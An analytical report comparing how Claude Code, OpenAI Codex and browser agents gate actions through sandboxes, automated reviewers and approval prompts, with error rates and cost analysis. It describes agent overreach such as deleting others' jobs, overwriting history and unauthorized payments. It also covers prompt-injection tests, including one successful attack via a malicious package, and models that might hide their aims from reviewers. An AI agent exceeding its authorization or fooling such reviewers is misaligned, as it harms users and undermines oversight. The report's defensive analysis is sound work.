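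The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes tool output, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate check scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the output looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

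Removing the agent's messages and the tool output from what the reviewer sees improves accuracy as well as security. When they were included, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overreach, where the agent exceeds what the user authorized with no attacker involved. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

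The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster and tries to delete the job with the closest name. The reviewer cannot see the search results, so it cannot tell who owns the job. It should block the deletion, since the user never named that job.

Under the rules, any action the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a request to clean up old branches does not cover deleting a batch of branches on the shared server. More than 20 default rules block actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs, using credentials the agent happened to find, and pushing code straight to a project's main branch. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the user is working in, but an organization can add its own servers and storage.

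Anthropic has changed the reviewer repeatedly. In June, Anthropic instructed it to block several commands that discard uncommitted work unless the user had asked for that. The reviewer later began to receive some facts about the workspace, such as whether there is uncommitted work and whether a code upload is going to a public repository. Since August or earlier, it has also been designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the organization. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

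### Early error rates

Anthropic's first published results covered three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless actions from its employees' real use of Claude Code. The second contained cases of overreach, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The third contained examples of attempted data theft that Anthropic generated.

| Version of the reviewer | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
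|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it lets through more than twice as much overreach. Under the formula for an automated reviewer, and leaving aside the small running cost, the second pass is worth adding when the expected harm per action (pH) is less than about 78% of the cost of a false block (b). If a false block costs $2, the threshold is about $1.56. Anthropic may never have done this calculation, but shipping both passes implies a similar judgment about how much a developer's interrupted work is worth.

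The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it reflects only about nine misses in 52 cases. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a model to spot too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but had not found a fix worth its side effects.

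*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness by giving Claude Code tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it exempts edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. The tasks were meant to be hard to judge, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since that test in April. But people do give vague instructions, and the result suggests that the 17% figure could be much too low for users who do so often.

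Reviewers also can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing the files that a build produces. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one folder it might remove only the build output, and in another the source code and its entire history. Neither an automatic reviewer that sees only the command nor a person looking at a permission prompt can tell which will happen. The paper proposes running each command in a disposable copy first and judging what it did.

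### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

A miss rate is most useful when there is something to compare it with. For its August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The sessions took place in a test environment, and nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

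The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only the testers or only auto mode caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

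The people caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Adding routine prompts to auto mode would therefore have gained almost nothing in this test.

Testers' attention also seemed to wear off. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on habituation. However, Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 or more prompts may simply have been faster and less careful workers.

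With the invented costs used earlier, the break-even catch rate was 10%. A tester would barely meet that rate at the start of a session and would fall below it after seeing 50 prompts.

The experiment is good evidence that people who click through many prompts give weak protection. It says much less about people who review carefully, for several reasons:

- The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of work.
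- They were being paid to complete a coding task, which gave them a reason to keep going.
- The vendor picked commands that were clearly dangerous. Real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving, and the reviewer does worse on it than the 89% figure suggests if the earlier 17% miss rate still holds.
- Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions.

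The testers could have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, which would push the other way, but the effect would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison (2026), a developer who writes often about agent security, responded to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

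### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, before the default changed. The sessions came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data, and its safety systems had flagged them for review. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 is roughly as severe as deleting rows from a live company database.

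Harm the user had not explicitly requested, at that level or above, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, in the kind of work they did or in how much damage their agents could do. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but that comparison has the same problem.

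The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. The safety systems may have flagged auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they ran longer or included blocked actions. If so, the flagged auto mode group would contain a larger share of harmless sessions, and its percentage would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. The whole gap would disappear if auto mode sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to settle this.

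Manual sessions may also have included many commands that no person approved. Broad allow rules take effect in Manual mode but not in auto mode, and about half of command-line users had written at least one rule. If some of the harm in the manual group came from commands that ran without a prompt, the comparison supports replacing Manual mode as people used it, but it is weak evidence of how well the prompts worked.

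### Tests by two outside firms

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

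Across both sets of attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure slightly overstates the reviewer's performance, because Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making its changes. If the reviewer also started out missing 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported improvement would bring its miss rate on those to about 8%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted.

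The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as fraud or data theft, and ran each ten times.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode (average) | 0.09% |
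| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but the second row suggests that the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, since almost every attack on Claude failed even with no reviewer. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the reviewer almost nothing to prevent. In this test, changing modes had a much larger benefit in Codex, where the success rate fell by more than two-thirds.

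The comparison between companies also needs care. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in each company's own browser extension. The test used the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which might have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol, unless Anthropic had since trained its newer models to resist similar attacks.

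The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, repeat only 72 scenarios, so the result is also less conclusive than it sounds. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% of scenarios, and attackers will look for the ones that work. Willison asked for independent confirmation and described one possible attack, in which the instructions for running a project's tests include downloading a malicious package. On 27 August, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's account of a successful attack on auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the cleanup command.

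### Where Anthropic still wants a person to check

When Anthropic first described the reviewer, it said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement still advises users to personally review Claude's changes to important production systems.

This is consistent with an experiment in which people caught so little, because careful review is worth much more than habitual clicking. The cost rule gives a rough threshold if we use the earlier invented values and the automatic reviewer's early error rates of 17% and 0.4%. Asking a person who catches 90% of unwanted actions is then worthwhile when an action could do more than about $6,900 of harm. Below that, the automatic reviewer is cheaper. A person who catches 13.6% is never the better choice,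 however much harm an action could do.

Anthropic's advice therefore works only if people pay attention when it matters. Switching to Manual mode for a whole session is a poor way to achieve this, because the important prompt may arrive after 50 trivial ones. A more promising option is for a team to leave auto mode on and write an ask rule that always produces a prompt before a command that changes its live servers. Such prompts would be rare, and each would be worth reading.

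Developers who know which commands are dangerous can write that rule in a minute, but those who don't will probably keep the default. Soldani therefore puts the choice of default mode for each group of staff, and who may change it, first among the decisions an organization should make before adopting Claude Code.

The evidence is more limited for the other Claude apps. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data in the announcement are specifically about Claude Code. Coders usually have version control, so the reviewer can safely ignore edits inside a project. Someone who asks Claude to reorganize a folder of contracts may have no earlier version to restore.

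## OpenAI Codex: freedom inside a boundary, review at its edge

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands without review because a sandbox limits what they can reach. A person or a second model reviews only requests to go outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a model reviews most shell commands before they run.

### Two settings that a single scale would merge

In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how users can combine them, and four of the combinations show how much the results can differ.

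| Sandbox | Approval policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | Codex can read files but change nothing |
| Workspace write | On request | Codex works freely in the project folder and asks before going further |
| Workspace write | Never ask | Codex works freely in the project folder, and anything beyond it fails |
| Full access | Never ask | Codex can change any file and use the network |

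Three of these four combinations never interrupt the user. On the five-level scale from Feng and colleagues, all three would be at or near level 5, where the user only observes. But a mistake with full access could wipe the user's home folder, while one in read-only mode would do almost no harm.

In a folder under version control, Codex defaults to workspace write with approval on request and no network access. It can edit files in the workspace and run the project's tests without asking, but it asks before changing a file outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network. In a folder without version control, where edits are harder to undo, Codex recommends read-only mode.

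Even so, a few places inside the project stay read-only, including the .git folder, which holds the project's history, and the .codex folder, which can hold Codex's own settings. This helps prevent Codex from quietly loosening its own restrictions, as programs could in Windows 7. One small drawback is that saving a commit needs approval, because it writes to .git.

The lack of network access matters as much as the limit on files. If a malicious package tricks Codex into running a command that reads a password, the command can't send it anywhere. Web content can still get in through Codex's search tool. By default, the tool uses an index OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, but OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

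OpenAI has also dropped a policy called "untrusted", under which Codex could edit files but asked before running any command outside a known-safe set. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* suggested the read-only sandbox with approval on request as a replacement. Users who want more approval prompts now get them mainly by choosing a more restrictive sandbox.

### Who answers a request

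When Codex needs to act outside its sandbox, the request can go to the user or to Auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer, or there may be no one to approve it. In March 2026, before Auto-review existed, OpenAI's *Codex* documentation described scheduled tasks that normally ran without prompts, so any action outside the sandbox failed. That is safe, but it leaves some tasks unfinished.

Auto-review weighs an action's risk against what the user has authorized. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorization from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

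The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer receives neither the agent's messages nor tool output. In the earlier example of deleting a job on a shared computing cluster, Codex's reviewer could identify the job's owner from the search results, but it could also be exposed to instructions an attacker had planted in them.

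After a refusal, Codex must not pursue the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry also goes through the reviewer. The reviewer treats the user's approval as strong evidence of authorization but can still refuse.

Some approval requests always go to a person, including requests to control another app on the user's computer. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that, in a test, OpenAI's agent for office tasks checked in "to an almost irritating level" before it wrote files or opened apps. A sandbox around files and commands does little to reduce these requests when the agent works in third-party apps.

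### From 10,000 actions to three interruptions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – refused | 7 |
| After a refusal, continued by a safer route | 4 |
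| After a refusal, stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for only three. That is a ratio of 240, which OpenAI reports as roughly 200 times fewer interruptions. With so few interruptions, one more would lower the ratio to 180 and one fewer would raise it to 360.

The sandbox saves far more time than Auto-review does. At half a minute per prompt, approving all 10,000 actions would take about 83 hours. The sandbox cuts this to six hours, and Auto-review then cuts the six hours to 90 seconds.

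The 240 may overstate what users would notice, because they can approve a type of action for a whole session. If a developer had done that for downloads from one site, one prompt would have covered several of the 720 requests. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

### What the test results measure

A reviewer that approved everything would cause no interruptions at all, so OpenAI also tested whether Auto-review refuses dangerous actions.

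| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overreach | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injection: remote code execution, theft of secrets, uploads to outsiders | 99.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% refused |
| MonitoringBench [Hard] | At least one action refused in 96.1% of cases |

The 99.1% measures how often the reviewer agrees with OpenAI's staff, who may have approved some of those requests without reading them. The other 0.9% could be needless refusals or justified ones, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were of each.

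OpenAI used synthetic cases for the safety tests because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. With synthetic cases, a vendor can test each kind of danger many times and compare versions of a reviewer before release. These tests can't show how often the reviewer will approve something dangerous in practice, because that also depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose the reviewer misses 9.7% of dangerous requests, as it did with synthetic overreach, and the share of actions that become boundary requests is the same as in the snapshot. It would then miss one dangerous request about every 143,000 actions if one boundary request in 1,000 is dangerous, or about every 14,000 actions if one in 100 is.

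Synthetic cases may also be easier than real ones. Whether a real action is overreach often depends on what the user meant by a vague instruction, and such cases are hard to invent convincingly. Anthropic's reviewer missed a larger share of real overreach, but the two reviewers and sets of cases are too different to compare directly.

The prompt-injection result falls from 99.3% to 90.2% when OpenAI includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, they were poor test cases, but the lower figure is still more relevant to someone who mainly worries about deleted files.

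The MonitoringBench score is easier to earn than it looks, because the reviewer gets credit for refusing any one action in a run. If a harmful run had ten actions and the refusals were independent, a reviewer that refused 28% of actions would still score about 96%. Some of the damage might also be done before the first refusal.

All these results date from April 2026, when the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, and its tests suggested that stronger models are better at spotting danger and judging what the user intended.

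### Do prompts push people towards less secure settings?

OpenAI's main argument for Auto-review is that frequent prompts make people less safe. Some users respond by switching to full access, some write very broad rules, and others approve commands they don't understand. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

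Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, shows a similar pattern. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of interactive command-line sessions. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned approvals off from the start, compared with about a quarter for Claude Code.

Many people avoid prompts, but it is less clear how much danger this puts them in. Some of them run the agent in a container that already isolates it. OpenAI recommends full access inside a suitably configured container when Codex's own sandbox can't run there. A count of sessions without prompts includes both these users and people who turned prompts off on a laptop that stores their passwords.

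The argument also depends on which setting people used before Auto-review. People who switch from full access gain a sandbox and a reviewer, while those who switch from manual approval keep the same sandbox but give up their own checks, which is a loss only if they were reading the prompts. By late April, Auto-review accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage (the amount of text the model processes) within OpenAI, but the company doesn't report which setting those users had before. Its administrators also don't let staff use full access, so adoption there is weak evidence of whether other people would give up full access for Auto-review.

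### Limiting reach before choosing prompts

A vendor or deployer can also reduce approval prompts by adjusting the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to do this first when too many mundane actions need review. They can add a specific folder to the sandbox, or write a narrow rule that allows "cargo test", which runs the tests in a Rust project.

OpenAI (2026) describes its own setup in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*:

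- Staff can use the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes but not full access.
- Codex can write to each developer's main development folder.
- A network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
- Certain commands that only look things up, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without approval.
- Auto-review handles requests to cross the boundary.
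- Logs record the user's request, the approval decisions and the results, so security staff can work out why Codex did something unusual.

The cost rule helps explain why reach should come first. If the sandbox and version control keep the worst likely loss inside a project to $200, well below the earlier example's threshold of about $556, no prompt inside the project is worth its cost, even for an attentive user. Setting the boundary first also makes it much easier to see where prompts belong. Users then see fewer prompts, which should help them stay attentive.

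A wider sandbox is riskier because Codex can act without review in every folder the sandbox includes. A developer's main folder may hold all of their projects. According to OpenAI's documentation, the .git folder at the top level of each writable folder is read-only, so the Git histories of projects in subfolders may not be protected.

### What Auto-review cannot see

In the snapshot, 92.8% of actions stayed inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check them. Codex could overwrite a day of uncommitted work there without triggering a review. It could also write a faulty build script that does no harm until the developer runs it outside the sandbox.

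OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends additional methods for that problem, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

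### Free to use, but still not the default

Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but OpenAI had not made it the default in Codex by late October 2026. To use it in the desktop app, users had to select "Approve for me" in the approvals menu. In early September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop users first had to enable Auto-review in the settings, which only added it to the menu. Anthropic has made the opposite choice of default for Claude Code.

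OpenAI did change the price of automatic reviews, which in May could add to a user's Codex usage. Codex Resets' *Tibo’s 28-day Codex challenge*, an outside log of product announcements, gives 6 October as the date reviews became free for everyone signed in through ChatGPT. On 10 November, OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* still listed them as free and not counted toward plan limits. People who use Codex with an API key don't get free reviews.

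A lower price gives people who already know about Auto-review one less reason to avoid it. But the research on defaults suggests that many users will never open the settings and will keep answering Codex's requests themselves.

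## Browser and personal agents: confirming purchases, messages and logins

Claude Code and Codex can let an agent edit project files without asking because the user can usually restore the old version. Browser and personal agents often take actions that the user can't undo. An airline may refuse to refund a ticket for the wrong date, and the user can't take back an email once a client has read it.

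These mistakes can also hurt people who never chose a permission mode. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Every kind occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the high-autonomy incidents included actions nobody could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. The collection includes only reported incidents, so it can't show how common these harms are. If an agent mentions a relative's illness in a group email, for example, the relative never had a chance to refuse. The harm in the cost rule should therefore include harm to other people, which a user choosing a mode may well leave out.

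The user may be unable to judge a technical prompt. A developer can read a shell command, but someone who asks an agent to sort their invoices probably can't tell what a 40-line script will do to them. Almost anyone can check the price, date or recipient of a purchase or message, so users could catch a much larger share of mistakes from a clear prompt before a payment than from a prompt before a command.

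### Confirm, watch or refuse

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes three safeguards for an early browser agent: refusing high-risk tasks, asking before critical actions, and monitoring for threats. Later products combine refusal, confirmation and supervision in different ways. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) with two newer guides, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. ChatGPT agent, which the AI Agent Index placed at levels 2–4, is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs former users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser.

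| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Claude in Chrome, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | Purchases, emails and other actions that affect the outside world | New websites; bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering sensitive information |
| Needs the user there | While it is logged in to email, banking and similar sites | To sign in and enter security codes | No general rule |
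| Refuses | Gambling, buying regulated goods, transfers between financial accounts | Some actions, which the guide doesn't list | Purchases, trades, creating accounts, permanent deletions, handling card or ID data |

ChatGPT agent's "Watch Mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation, but an open tab is weak evidence that the user is paying attention. The cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer, and it pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. People are poor at watching automation that mostly works, so this may be an improvement on Watch Mode, provided the agent stops at the right steps.

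According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, in July 2026 the cloud browser could not sign in or pay, and a task would stop if it needed either. By August, users could sign in through a secure form, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes. The password goes straight to the remote browser without passing through the model, and a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. But the browser stays signed in until the login expires or the user clears it, so someone who signs in to check one bill also gives later tasks access to that account.

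By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT judge addresses itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before a payment on an allowed site, which is sensible because a user who trusts a shop hasn't necessarily agreed to buy something from it. ChatGPT may also use a connected app instead of the browser, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for apps, so a user who knows the browser's rules may not know which rules apply to a given task.

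By late August 2026, Claude in Chrome's newer side panel used an automated reviewer by default, before Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its other apps. The guide's main gap is that sending an email is on neither the list of actions that always need permission nor the list of prohibited ones, so in automatic mode the reviewer may let one go out without a prompt. Anthropic advises users to monitor the task closely, or consider switching to manual approval, when it involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

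Other vendors require approval by default. When ChatGPT's desktop app gained access to Apple Messages in August 2026, it asked the user to approve the text and recipients before sending, according to OpenAI's Indonesian release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. Mistral goes further. According to its *Safety and approvals* page, its Work agent needs approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

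### Does the agent ask when it should?

In Claude Code, ordinary software can check each command and ask the user for approval. This is harder in a browser, where the next action may be a click and software can't easily tell whether it pays for a flight or enlarges a photo. OpenAI therefore trains the model to recognize actions that need confirmation and gives it a written policy to follow. This adds a new risk that the model may fail to ask. If an agent asks 91% of the time and the user catches 90% of the mistakes shown, together they catch about 82% of mistakes.

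In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that needed it. OpenAI thought the true rate was higher because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. It was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, refusing only 89% of them, compared with 98% for a version of Operator.

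According to a summary by Tabbit, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 98% on confirming financial transactions, 99% on confirming high-risk communications and 93% on confirmations in general. The tests may differ, so 98% is not necessarily a decline from 100%. At that rate, the agent would still make one payment in 50 without asking. The scores don't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would get 100%.

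OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the effect of adding the written policy. To provoke mistakes, the tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files or accounts, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: unauthorized external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% |
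| GPT-6 Astra: unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra: unauthorized external messages | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. But Astra without the policy did slightly better than Sol with it, so training a better model can matter as much as writing better rules. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorized transaction in about one in 23 hard cases. Because the model has to interpret the policy, it is a weaker safeguard than a sandbox.

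The problem is harder for agents that run continuously. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by text, email and Slack. In one test, a dot did a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, and what it was allowed to do often changed without anyone telling it. It overstepped in moderate ways, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. In a separate test, it handled all 17 cases in which its permission explicitly changed. These tests are small, but they suggest that vendors should make each permission expire when its task ends, so that the agent doesn't have to work out which ones still apply.

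### What an approval prompt shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) used public documentation to survey 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running. The table shows five of their designs, including Manus, a general-purpose agent, and Devin, a coding agent.

| Product | What the user approves | What the prompt shows | How it reduces interruptions |
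|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each command or file edit | The raw command, or the changed lines | "Always allow"; a sandbox |
| Manus | Each terminal command | Little or no context | "Always Allow" |
| GitHub Copilot agent mode | Actions that leave the sandbox | A summary, with details on demand | No prompts inside the sandbox |
| Cursor | Each command | A summary with details on demand, in its admin version | Auto-Run, which skips approvals |
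| Devin | A plan, then the finished code change | The plan, then the changed lines | One approval for the whole plan |

The most common prompts tend to show the least information. Prompts to approve a single command are frequent and often show only the command, while prompts that show all the changed lines or an overall plan are fairly rare. Each click on "Always allow" also widens what the agent may do, and few products help users narrow those permissions again.

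Some less common designs would suit personal agents well. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users edit an action before approving it, so they could correct a wrong name in an email instead of rejecting the whole message. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, explains the risk when it asks for wider permissions, which should help people who don't understand the command.

Later releases have made part of the survey outdated. It reported that no product had adopted screening that adjusts to risk, although Codex came close, and that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The second claim was already doubtful in April, when auto mode was available as a preview. Automated review has since become the default in Claude Code and in Claude in Chrome's newer side panel.

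Wang, Li and Tian treated the industry's reliance on human approval as evidence that people are the more reliable judges. That argument is now much weaker, but two of their others still hold. A model can't know a preference the user never stated, and an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the reviewer.

### Asking only about sensitive messages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested a middle setting on 450 people in the United States. Participants supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three settings:

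- No autonomy: the participant approved or edited every message before the agent sent it.
- Full autonomy: the agent sent every message itself, and the participant could only watch.
- Risk-based autonomy: the agent sent most messages itself but held back any that a second model flagged as possibly sensitive, until the participant approved.

They also varied whether the agent could use all of the personal information, only the non-sensitive part, or none. That made nine groups of 50.

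People whose agents had risk-based autonomy reported less privacy concern (by 0.79 points on the rating scale) and more trust (by 0.49) than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks. The warnings about sensitive content were the same in each setting, so a likely explanation is that people read more carefully when they had fewer messages to check. Full autonomy did not differ significantly from approving every message in either privacy concern or trust.

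Limiting the agent's access to data had a bigger effect than changing when it asked. When the agent never received information participants wanted to keep private, concern fell by 1.39 points and trust rose by 0.88. This supports deciding which personal data an agent can access before deciding when it should ask, just as developers would set the sandbox before choosing the prompts.

The study took about 15 minutes, and leaking information to a simulated aunt has no consequences. Aiming for user trust is also risky for a vendor, because if the second model fails to flag a sensitive message, the user sees no prompt and may trust the agent more than they should.

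### Finding mistakes in finished work

When an agent asks less often, users have to rely more on checking its work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research that asks before irreversible actions.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

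The last study tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were (0.85). These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

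People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A confirmation prompt should therefore show the cart, dates and total from the website rather than the agent's account of what it did.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. Assume, using invented values, that 2% of the agent's bookings contain a mistake, that the user catches 90% of the mistakes shown in a confirmation prompt, and that answering a prompt takes $0.50 worth of the user's time. A prompt before paying for a $600 nonrefundable ticket prevents $10.80 of expected loss (0.02 × 0.9 × $600), well above $0.50. A prompt before reserving a room with free cancellation, where a mistake causes perhaps $10 of trouble, prevents only $0.18, which is less than the user's time is worth.

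| Step | Risk-based default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights and hotels on public sites | Continue | The user can ignore a bad result |
| Sign in to the airline's website | **Stop** for the user to sign in | The agent gains lasting access to an account |
| Enter a passport number | **Stop** and show which site will receive it | The user can't take the number back |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Continue, then report the cancellation deadline | A mistake is cheap to fix until then |
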